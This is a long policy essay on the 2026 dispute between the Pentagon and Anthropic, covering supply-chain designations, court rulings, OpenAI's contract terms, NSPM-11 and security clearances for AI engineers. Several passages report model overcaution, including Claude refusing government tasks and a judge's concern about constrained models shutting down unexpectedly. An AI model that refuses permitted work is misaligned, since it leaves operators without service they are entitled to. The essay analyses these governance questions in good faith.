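Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, swore that the company proposed a clause stating that the licence gave it no right to "control or veto lawful Department of War operational decision‑making". The clause resembles the one that Google reportedly accepted, but it would not have settled the dispute, because Anthropic still wanted two uses prohibited. Heck also swore that Pentagon negotiators never raised the fear that Anthropic might disrupt operations by technical means.

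### "Any lawful use" and the published contracts

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth instructed his department to put "any lawful use" language in every contract to buy AI services. Such a clause lets the department use a model for anything the law allows and bars the supplier from adding its own prohibitions. Anthropic agreed to this except for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, partly for technical reasons. It thought that if officials used Claude for surveillance, it might collect far more information than they intended and break civil liberties law by accident. It also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill without a human decision.

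The clause establishes who decides how the system is used, but not who can access the machines or adjust the filters. OpenAI accepted a version of it in February and claims to have kept much of the technical control. The extracts it has published let the department use its system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with operational requirements and established safety protocols. OpenAI says it will not supply a model without its safeguards and that its security-cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". The extracts do not define that phrase, which could mean that researchers approve each new use or only that they receive reports of problems.

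The extracts are also weaker than OpenAI's description of its red lines. They bar the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own where "law, regulation, or Department policy" requires human control. If policy stopped requiring human control for some weapon, that sentence would no longer forbid the use, and OpenAI would have to rely on its filters and its refusal to install models outside the cloud. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing. One extract cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, but "Department policy" is undated, and no published extract rules out later changes.

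On 2 March OpenAI announced an addition to the contract, under which the system may not be "intentionally used" to watch "U.S. persons and nationals", including through personal data bought from commercial brokers. Intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. The addition closes a gap, since agencies can buy data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. It does little about Anthropic's worry that a model might gather too much without anybody intending it.

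OpenAI says it could end the contract if the department broke the terms. Because OpenAI runs the service, it could then withdraw it. Ending the contract would be a less practical remedy for the supplier of an installed copy, since a government could keep using the copy while lawyers argued about whether it was allowed to.

In May the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, which gives none of the terms. OpenAI and Google both accept lawful-use language but reportedly divide the technical control differently: OpenAI claims full discretion over its safeguards, while Google has promised to adjust its own on request.

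Civilian purchasing rules have focused on information. On 28 September 2026 the General Services Administration issued a clause for buying large language models, effective from 19 October. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that the clause applies when government data goes into the model or comes out of it. Contractors must notify the government of model changes and incidents, pass certain duties on to subcontractors, and plan for returning and deleting data when the contract ends. A contractor remains responsible even if another company developed the model, so it has to obtain the same promises from that developer. The notice requirement should prevent a model from being changed without the customer's knowledge. However, a supplier may not have to report a newly discovered fault if the model has not changed and there has been no security incident.

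On 20 October the Pentagon issued contract templates to enforce a 2025 order requiring AI to be truthful and ideologically neutral. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that officials may ask suppliers about training, evaluations and safeguards. A supplier has 15 business days to answer a complaint about an output. The White House budget office's underlying rules also cover companies that resell someone else's model, and these companies may have to disclose the filters and standing instructions they have added, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. The rules do not bind national security systems, although agencies may apply them there. The same disclosures would help an engineer diagnose a safety fault, but 15 business days is far too long to wait for an answer about a dangerous fault.

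### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum on AI in national security, on 5 June 2026. It requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary is able to prevent the use of, disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. Agencies must also ensure that no company or adversary is able to materially modify such a system "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

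The memorandum does not make clear whether its exception for prior approval covers only modifying a system or also disabling and degrading it. If it covers only modification, a supplier is not allowed to have the ability to switch a system off, even with permission. The White House fact sheet applies the exception to all three, so an agency could authorise a supplier to suspend a faulty model in an emergency. That reading is better for safety, but the memorandum is the binding document.

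The rule also covers a company's ability to stop a model, and a company that hosts a model keeps that ability whatever it has signed. A strict reading of NSPM-11 would therefore push agencies away from hosted services like OpenAI's and towards running copies on their own machines. The reference to contractual clauses suggests a softer reading, in which a binding promise not to interfere would be enough. Agencies will have to choose between these readings when they write contracts, and under the strict one they would lose the developer's monitoring.

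As far as the law allows, agency heads must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies. This also applies to subcontractors. The government can terminate for default, which treats the company as having broken the contract and can leave it liable for the cost of a replacement. It can also terminate for convenience, and then it normally pays for work already done. An agency head may grant a waiver of up to a year where national security requires it, and must report each waiver in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days.

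The memorandum does not define what counts as a pattern of conduct. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring, in Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, read the provision as aimed at companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. Their reading goes further than the text, which restricts a supplier's capabilities and does not mention usage policies. But a company that saw the Pentagon exclude Anthropic would probably read it the same way. A cautious supplier might then hesitate to ask a second time for a faulty model to be suspended.

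The memorandum's 90-day tasks were due on 3 September. They included a new version of the autonomous weapons directive that OpenAI's contract cites, a policy for governing AI in national security systems, and a classified annex. By 3 October, agencies were to have updated their purchasing procedures and submitted a joint security strategy and standard testing methods. It is unclear which of these tasks agencies have finished. The annex is secret, and White House officials review the strategy and testing methods before any publication, so an agency could meet a deadline without the public knowing. The Pentagon's October templates implement the order on ideological bias, so they are not evidence that these tasks were finished. Of the tasks, the revised weapons directive matters most for OpenAI, because it would test the company's claim that its contract preserves the old policy.

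### A dangerous fault found after delivery

In a hypothetical case, intelligence analysts use a model to summarise long files. Months after delivery, the developer's engineers discover that, in files of several hundred pages, the model sometimes attributes one informant's claim to two informants. An analyst who reads the summary will take a rumour for a confirmed report. If commanders choose targets partly from such summaries, the fault could kill people.

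If the developer hosts the model, its engineers can act within hours. They can return to an earlier version that lacks the fault, or make the software reject very long files while they train a repaired model. With access to usage records, they can also identify the summaries the model has already got wrong. This may be more urgent than the repair, because the false summaries will stay in the analysts' files after the model is fixed. On a classified service, only cleared staff could read those records. Under NSPM-11, the developer would also need approval for any material change, and a service that suddenly rejects long files is the kind of interruption commanders fear. The contract could approve a few emergency measures in advance.

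Suppose a developer's engineers find that its model makes errors when it summarises long files. If the government uses an installed copy supported by the developer's cleared staff, the engineers warn those staff, who reproduce the fault on real files but cannot switch anything off. Officials can limit the length of files that day, because the limit is set in the surrounding software. Repairing the model takes longer. The cleared staff are not allowed to show uncleared colleagues the secret files that produced the worst errors, so they have to write harmless imitations of them. The developer then trains a new version, which the cloud company and the department's reviewers inspect before anyone installs it. Until then, analysts use the faulty model with the length limit. Only the government can trace the bad summaries, and only if it kept suitable records.

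A developer barred from military work might discover a fault through commercial customers who use a related model, while some military units could still be running the old copy. When the Pentagon ordered commanders in March to remove Claude, it allowed exemptions for mission-critical work with no viable alternative, if the unit submitted a plan to reduce the risk (CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). The developer could write to the department or publish a warning, but it would have no cleared employee on site to reproduce the fault, and no contract would require officials to read the warning.

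Officials who had formally classed the company as a security risk would also have reason to distrust the warning, and they would be even more suspicious of a replacement model. If the warning reached the right unit, that unit could limit the length of files on its own. Otherwise, it would have to give up a system that it had already said had no substitute. NSPM-11 offers a partial solution because its waivers may cover testing arrangements and threat-intelligence sharing. An agency head could use a waiver to keep a channel for fault reports open after ending the main contract.

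### The supplier's veto and the loss of repairs

The military's objection to a supplier's veto applies even when the supplier means well. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in court, made the case in terms of accountability. He argued that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations" (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, 2026). An officer planning an operation needs to know beforehand whether the software will work. A supplier's remote connection also gives foreign spies another way into the system.

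This objection is strong when the supplier hosts the model, but much weaker for an installed copy like Claude Gov, which Anthropic could not reach. The Pentagon then signed a contract with OpenAI that, by OpenAI's own account, left the company with more continuing technical control than Anthropic had. OpenAI had accepted lawful-use language and Anthropic had not, so officials seem to have cared more about whether a company would refuse some uses than about whether it had the technical means to block them. A rule that only removes the supplier's technical control would not address that concern, because the supplier could still decline to provide the next version. Models are improving so fast that a government with an older copy will soon want a new one.

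Once the supplier loses access, it can no longer see misuse, trace a fault through past outputs or correct it quickly, and the government has to monitor the system with staff who know the model less well. It is hard to estimate how often this will matter, since classified users rarely publish their failures. The drawback is probably small for a model that drafts routine memos and large for one that helps select targets, but commanders are also least willing to let an outsider switch off a targeting system.

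A contract can separate the power to switch off a system from the power to repair it. It could deny the supplier any means of stopping the system but require it to report faults and keep cleared staff close enough to investigate them. NSPM-11 permits this, because it allows modifications that the government knows about and approves. But it sets no deadline for officials to answer an urgent warning and does not require them to test a repair that the supplier offers. Without such duties, the supplier could meet all its obligations under the contract and the faulty model could still be running months later.

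## How the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

Until the last week of February 2026, the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. Its counterintelligence and security agency had vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025. In June it joined the General Services Administration in approving Claude for the most sensitive unclassified work, and in July its AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Claude's terms of use limited its use for surveillance and autonomous weapons, but according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, officials did not regard those limits as a security risk at the time.

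### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for AI tools. Officials told Anthropic it would have to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses. The emails were polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

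Officials later cited two episodes as reasons for distrust. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. The offer made the limits more flexible, but Michael understandably objected, since an officer might have had to phone a company for permission in the middle of an operation.

In the other episode, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's part in a military operation abroad while talking to a company that supplied the Pentagon with software. Anthropic filed press reports identifying the operation as the January capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The court record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's reliability, the legality of the operation or something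 else. Michael identified no attempt to stop Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to it. Officials still counted the question against the company. A question like this during active operations would alarm many commanders, but a developer can't judge whether its model is safe for a task without asking what the task is.

On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. He was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as an essential supplier. A government can need a product and distrust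 its maker, but the combination suggests that Hegseth mainly wanted better terms.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day at 3:47 p.m., before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred everyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". As worded, this ban would have stopped a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The government later conceded that no statute authorised it.

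Afterwards, Michael set out the case against Anthropic in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed formal determinations under two statutes on 3 March. Anthropic received the notices on 4 March. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two supply-chain statutes

In 2010, Congress passed the law that became 10 U.S.C. 3252 because it feared that a global electronics industry gave enemies a way into military systems. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The second statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives similar powers to civilian agencies as well.

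| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| What an exclusion covers | National security systems and technology bought for them | A wider range of information technology |
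| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none before the decision | Notice of the recommendation and, where security allows, the reasons for it |
| Chance to reply | The statute provides none | 30 days before the decision, but in an urgent case the agency may act first and hear the supplier afterwards |
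| Notice to Congress | Yes, with a discussion of less intrusive measures | Yes |
| Judicial review | Ordinary suit in a district court, with limits if the Secretary restricts disclosure | Petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days |

The difference in notice makes sense if section 3252 usually targets foreign enemies, who have no constitutional right to a hearing and might use a warning to hide evidence. It works badly for an American company that has publicly stated its terms.

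Under Section 4713, Anthropic would ordinarily have had 30 days to respond before Hegseth made a decision. The National Law Review reports that Hegseth skipped this step by finding an "urgent national security interest" that required immediate action. Yet the department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. Officials could justify the long removal period by arguing that removing Claude overnight would have been more dangerous than phasing it out, but that doesn't explain why they couldn't have heard Anthropic's response during the first 30 days.

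Because only the D.C. Circuit can review a decision under section 4713, Anthropic had to bring two cases. It filed both on 9 March.

### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

In California on 26 March, Lin suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 designation. She ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, holding that the three measures together were unlawful retaliation for speech.

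A company that claims retaliation under the First Amendment must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. Lin relied heavily on what officials had written. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael had written in his memorandum that the company's risk level was rising partly because it had become more hostile "through the press".

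The government argued that the result would have been the same if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin replied that the government had accepted the same limits for two years and had not mentioned a supply-chain risk until the quarrel became public. She also noted that signing would not have removed the supposed danger, because the government's own lawyers said Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what its contract allowed.

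The officials' language is strong evidence that they wanted to punish Anthropic, but the timing is weaker evidence. Hegseth tied his threat of the designation to a contract deadline and made it two days before Amodei publicly refused. Lin pointed out that the press had already covered the dispute widely by then, but an official who cared only about the contract could have acted on the same dates.

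Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by damaging its reputation and taking away its right to compete for federal work without first telling it the reasons or letting it respond. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a company the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". That court held that the government must disclose its unclassified evidence and allow a written reply before applying such a label, unless there is a specific need for urgency.

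Michael's main fear was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. At a hearing, the company could have told officials that it had no access to deployed copies, but it learned the reasons for its designation only after it sued.

Lin held that section 3252 covers covert attacks by an adversary, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or insisting on its terms. She also found that Hegseth had never properly considered less intrusive measures. He had asserted that none was available, and the six identical letters he sent to congressional committees discussed none. Ordinary purchasing rules would have let the Pentagon stop buying Claude. The government won only minor points, including the dismissal of a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

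The judgment does not force Claude on anyone. MeriTalk notes that it left the department free to choose another AI supplier by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the government

The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was more deferential from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. It weighed judicial interference in military purchasing during an active military conflict against what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". In June, Anthropic received the department's decision on whether to reconsider the exclusion, and the court combined a second petition with the first.

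The court ruled two to one for the government on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

Katsas read "any person" to cover a friendly American supplier as well as a foreign enemy. Anthropic argued that "otherwise manipulate" implies bad intent because the phrase takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". Katsas instead gave "manipulate" a neutral dictionary meaning, to "arrange, operate, or control". On this reading, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks. Katsas accepted that the company did so "with noble intentions" but held that intentions were irrelevant. He called the risk of manipulation a "certainty".

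The majority opinion relied on narrower facts than Michael's memorandum. By the time of the ruling, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court relied instead on Anthropic's training of the model, the updates it could in theory supply, and Claude's refusals of government tasks, which Anthropic had later resolved. The court also cited the dispute over the overseas operation.

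On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company favoured more regulation of AI. It also held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The majority considered any failure to follow the procedure harmless because hearing from Anthropic first would not have changed Hegseth's decision.

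That may be true of Hegseth, who had publicly called the decision final on 27 February. As a general rule it is troubling, because the officials least willing to listen would find it easiest to avoid holding a hearing. In a dispute about a complicated AI model, the hearing is also the only point at which the law requires the government to hear from the model's developers.

The two courts can both be right about the statutes, since one statute refers to an adversary and the other does not. Their constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Lin was judging much broader orders, and a court could reasonably consider Trump's government-wide ban retaliatory and a narrower military exclusion legitimate. But Hegseth made both designations on the same day over the same dispute, and the courts disagree about why he made them.

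### Whether an openly stated limit is a supply risk

The majority's view of motive makes practical sense, because a model that refuses to plan a rescue flight leaves the crew in the same danger whether a foreign spy or a conscientious engineer caused the refusal. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Such shutdowns can happen even when the developer has been honest, since a model trained to refuse one kind of task may also refuse permitted tasks that resemble it.

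The definition also covers too much else. Every developer arranges and controls how its model behaves by training it. OpenAI, which claims full discretion over its safeguards, would seem to fit the definition at least as well as Anthropic. So might a manufacturer whose drone software prevents takeoff when the battery is overheated. The manufacturer deliberately designed the drone not to carry out an order, which looks like manipulation on the majority's reading. No sensible official would exclude the manufacturer for that, but the definition would no longer prevent one from doing so.

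An agency must still find that the risk is significant, that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work. These conditions could protect the drone manufacturer, but they depend largely on the judgement of the official who wants the exclusion. The majority gave that judgement great weight.

Critics have focused on the breadth of the court's definition. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The trade association CCIA, in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), calls the precedent troubling and warns of uncertainty for contractors. CCIA has an interest in the case, since it had supported Anthropic in court and its members sell to the government, but the definition applies to contractors on either side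 of the argument.

Thayer is right that a supplier can endanger operations without meaning any harm, but he conflates a supplier's motives with its openness. Openness protects a mission in a way that good motives don't, because a buyer who knows about a restriction can test for it, keep a second model ready or buy from somebody else. The majority had good reason to disregard Anthropic's motives, but it should have given more weight to the fact that the Pentagon had known about both limits from the beginning.

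The quarrel was over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which were only contract terms, but the majority's ruling relied mainly on refusals trained into the model. If those refusals were the problem, the department could have demanded a version with fewer of them.

If the government had simply stopped buying Claude, other contractors might still have used the model in products they sold to the Pentagon. This is one good argument for the government's position. Lin thought ordinary rules on subcontractors could deal with the problem, and the department could also have written a ban into its new contracts. A contract ban would have been slower than a designation and would probably have missed some existing products, but it would have spared Anthropic a public label that Congress designed for security threats.

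The ruling's most worrying effect on safety is that it may discourage suppliers from being candid with the government. A developer that admits its model is unfit for some task, and trains it to refuse, may give officials evidence for excluding that developer. A less candid competitor would be less likely to be excluded, at least until its model failed.

### Taking Claude out of military systems

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all the department's systems and networks within 180 days, by 1 September. The order also covered the lists and marketplaces through which the department buys technology. Contractors had to stop using the products in their work for the department, and officials were to add the ban to current and future contracts.

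Civilian agencies moved faster, because cutting off a web service is much easier than removing a model from a classified system. The Treasury had removed Claude by the end of the first week of March. The Department of Homeland Security's leaders ordered firewall blocks, and the agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons told its teams to pause any work that used the model. Lin's injunction then suspended these measures. In April, National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* reported that the administration was letting government employees and contractors keep using Claude. The section 4713 designation remained in force, however, so the matter was still unsettled for defence contractors.

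The military kept using Claude after it announced the ban. It used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report summarised in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This suggests that officials considered the immediate risk of sabotage tolerable. They may still have believed the danger was real, since a commander in a war might reasonably prefer a distrusted tool to none.

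It is unclear how far the removal has gone. In an interview with CNBC on 20 November, Michael said the Pentagon was no longer using Claude for "war activities" or supply-chain work, but he did not rule out other uses. He also complained that Anthropic's terms prohibited weapons development, whereas RedState's account of the court case lists it among the uses the company had allowed.

The government also wanted Anthropic's newer technology. By April, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was deploying Mythos, according to news reports that Lin cited. The model is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Michael said in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because of its cyber abilities. His explanation is reasonable if officials were studying a dangerous capability, but it fits less well with the claim that the government could not trust Anthropic's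 models in its systems. Lin took it as a sign that officials did not really fear sabotage.

The Pentagon turned to Anthropic's competitors to replace Claude. OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the break, and the eight agreements for classified networks followed in May. Even with these agreements, the replacements may not be ready for every task Claude did, because a prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another. Neither the May announcement nor Michael's interview gave a cost for the switch or compared the new models' performance with Claude's, so it is hard to say what the military lost.

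The costs to industry are better documented. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation. One of its partners switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence. Trade associations told Lin that their members had lost contracts and faced rebuilding products that contained Claude. Anthropic feared losing at least half, and possibly all, of its revenue from defence-related customers, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026, if all the government's measures took effect.

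These forecasts come from an interested party, and the injunction blocked the broadest measures. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, so the exclusion did not ruin the company. A smaller developer that depended on defence contracts might have given in before any judge heard its case.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court (en banc). It argued that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition also argued that Hegseth had bypassed the statute's protections and that the majority had departed from the court's own due process decisions. Finally, it said the judges had ignored "straightforward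 evidence" of retaliation, The Vanguard USA reports.

The due process argument looks like the best prospect for a rehearing, because full courts often rehear cases to keep their own case law consistent. The panel ruled against Anthropic only five weeks after the *Hesai* decision. The government can distinguish *Hesai* by pointing to the urgent procedure in section 4713, but a court would then have to decide whether the matter was urgent.

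Former national security officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, and a group of Catholic theologians backed the petition on 20 October (Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). In its opposition, filed on 18 November, the government argued that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026)). That argument is difficult to accept because the majority's definition could apply to almost any technology supplier.

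Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take Anthropic's case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the court has since turned down a similar request, declining at the start of December to revisit a ruling that allowed faster deportations (Lotshaw, 2026, *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case*). But four judges thought that new government disclosures had made the facts of that case out of date, so the refusal is weak evidence about Anthropic's chances.

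The court had apparently not ruled on Anthropic's petition by early December. In the meantime the designation binds contractors, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises them to look for indirect as well as direct uses of Claude in their products. If Anthropic wins, it will be free to compete for military work again, but the Pentagon will not have to buy from it.

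## Clearances and nationality rules that decide which builders keep access

A developer that has a government contract and even controls the servers may still be unable to send its best engineers to look at a fault. Once a model works on classified files, every engineer who wants to see those files needs a security clearance, which is the government's decision that a person may have access to classified information. Export rules can go further and stop a foreign engineer from using the model at all, even in the developer's own office. OpenAI's promise to keep cleared safety researchers involved in its Pentagon service, for example, can apply only to researchers who can get a clearance.

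### How a person gets and loses a clearance

President Clinton set the main US clearance rules in a 1995 executive order. Only US citizens are eligible for a clearance. In rare cases, foreigners with skills that no cleared citizen can supply may get a limited permit, but it never covers Top Secret information.

A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor anyone applying for a security clearance, for work that requires access. The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, relatives abroad, foreign travel, debts, drug use and any criminal record. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carries out most of the investigations. It checks official records and, for a Top Secret clearance, usually interviews the applicant and people who know the applicant.

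An adjudicator then applies 13 published guidelines, known as SEAD-4, which cover areas including allegiance, foreign influence, money problems, drug use and the mishandling of protected information. Each guideline lists causes for concern and the facts that can reduce them. For example, a relative in another country is less of a concern if the applicant rarely speaks to him. The adjudicator considers the whole person but must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. Foreign influence is probably the hardest guideline for AI researchers to meet, since even those who are citizens often have parents or co-authors abroad.

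A clearance makes its holder eligible to see secrets, but to see any particular one, the holder must also have a "need to know", meaning that whoever controls the information accepts that the holder's work requires it. This second test could matter a great deal for AI safety, because an official may readily agree that an engineer needs the model's error logs, but not that she needs the intelligence reports that led to the errors.

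In late 2024, new Top Secret clearances took about eight months on average, even excluding the slowest tenth of cases, and Secret clearances took four to five months. The agency cut its backlog during 2025, so later applicants may have waited less. Some people get interim access much sooner, while the investigation continues, but officials can withdraw it without a hearing.

The government keeps checking people after granting them a clearance. Automated searches of criminal, financial and other records, called continuous vetting, have largely replaced reinvestigations every five or ten years. If officials find a problem, they can suspend access immediately. The suspension may last for months, and the employee generally can't appeal it.

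Officials must normally give written reasons for revoking a clearance. An employee of a defence contractor can reply, hire a lawyer and ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. Whoever loses can appeal to a board, which checks the judge's decision for mistakes but accepts no new evidence. The head of an agency can withhold any of these steps by personally certifying that it would reveal classified information.

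An engineer can also lose access when a classified contract ends, because her need for access ends with it. She has no decision to appeal, since nobody has found her untrustworthy. The engineers who supported Claude Gov would lose access this way if Anthropic's exclusion ended the work that justified their clearances.

### The company's clearance

The employer needs a sponsor and its own facility clearance. Its most senior manager, security officer and insider-threat official must hold personal clearances at the same level as the facility. Other executives can remain uncleared if the board formally excludes them from classified matters. A developer would therefore probably have to exclude a head of safety who is a foreign citizen, though he might be best able to judge a fault.

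Officials also examine foreign ownership, control or influence, which means checking whether a foreign interest has the power to direct the company's affairs in a way that could expose secrets, even if it has never used that power. Companies must disclose any foreign holding of 5 per cent or more. If the foreign investor has no seat on the board, a resolution barring it from classified work may be enough. If it owns a majority, the government can require the company to put cleared US citizens on the board and, in the strictest arrangement, give them nearly all of the owner's voting power.

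These rules affect frontier developers because several have raised money from state investment funds in the Gulf and Singapore. The funds' stakes are mostly small, so they are unlikely to prevent a clearance, but negotiating the protections takes time. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic. If a government urgently wanted help from a developer without a clearance, clearing the company would take longer than clearing its individual engineers.

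### Why the courts rarely help

Thomas Egan was a labourer at a naval base in Washington State that serviced Trident nuclear submarines. In 1983 the Navy refused him a security clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking, and then dismissed him because every job at the base required one. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled five to three that the board could not review the Navy's reasons for refusing the clearance.

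Justice Harry Blackmun reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that granting one means predicting how a person will behave. An agency may refuse whenever it has doubts. The board would have reversed the burden by making the Navy prove its case on the balance of the evidence. Blackmun also traced the power over military secrets to the president's role as commander in chief, and he doubted that outsiders could judge how much risk an agency should accept. The board could still check whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed its own procedures. Congress can expressly provide for more review, and it has given some protection to whistleblowers who hold clearances.

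A safety engineer who lost her clearance after criticising a model would therefore probably not persuade a court that the agency had misjudged her. She might do better by claiming that officials had punished her for her speech. In *Webster v. Doe*, a few months after *Egan*, the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims, but lower courts disagree about how far that reasoning applies to clearances. Even if she won, it might be too late to help, because the government could have replaced the model by then.

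### Clearances withdrawn by presidential order

Presidents can also bypass the guidelines. Chris Krebs ran the government's civilian cybersecurity agency until Trump dismissed him in November 2020 for vouching for the security of that year's election. On 9 April 2025 Trump signed a memorandum ordering agencies to revoke Krebs's clearance. It also ordered them to suspend the clearances of people at organisations associated with him, including his employer, the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, while officials reviewed whether those clearances served the national interest. Trump accused Krebs of abusing his office but made no individual finding about his colleagues. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees held clearances. Krebs resigned from the company a week after the memorandum.

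A similar order could do far more damage to an AI developer that supports a model on a classified network. All of its cleared engineers would lose access on the same day, regardless of their conduct, and the government would lose their help with fixing faults. The threat of such an order would also give executives a reason to let an outspoken colleague go. SentinelOne's staff lost their clearances because of where they worked, unlike J. Robert Oppenheimer, who lost his in 1954 after a hearing about him personally.

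Judges have since resisted orders of this kind. In 2025 four district judges in Washington struck down Trump's orders against law firms, including the parts that suspended clearances. In the Perkins Coie case, Judge Beryl Howell found *Egan* different because the firm was asking her to decide whether the president could penalise a whole firm for its clients and views, not whether any individual could keep a secret. That December, Judge Amir Ali blocked the use of another presidential memorandum against Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, but left agencies free to review his clearance in the ordinary way.

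Howell's distinction is sound, because *Egan* protects predictions about individuals and a blanket suspension makes none. But the government appealed the law firm rulings, and district court decisions do not bind other courts. An official who wanted to remove one inconvenient engineer could also avoid such a ruling by citing a guideline.

### Deemed exports and the order of 12 June 2026

Clearances apply to government secrets, but export rules can apply to a company's own technology. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". For example, if an engineer from India opens a controlled file in San Francisco, her employer may need a licence from the Commerce Department, just as if it had sent the file to India.

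US citizens and permanent residents (green-card holders) are not foreign persons under these rules. A permanent resident can therefore work freely under export law but is ineligible for an ordinary security clearance.

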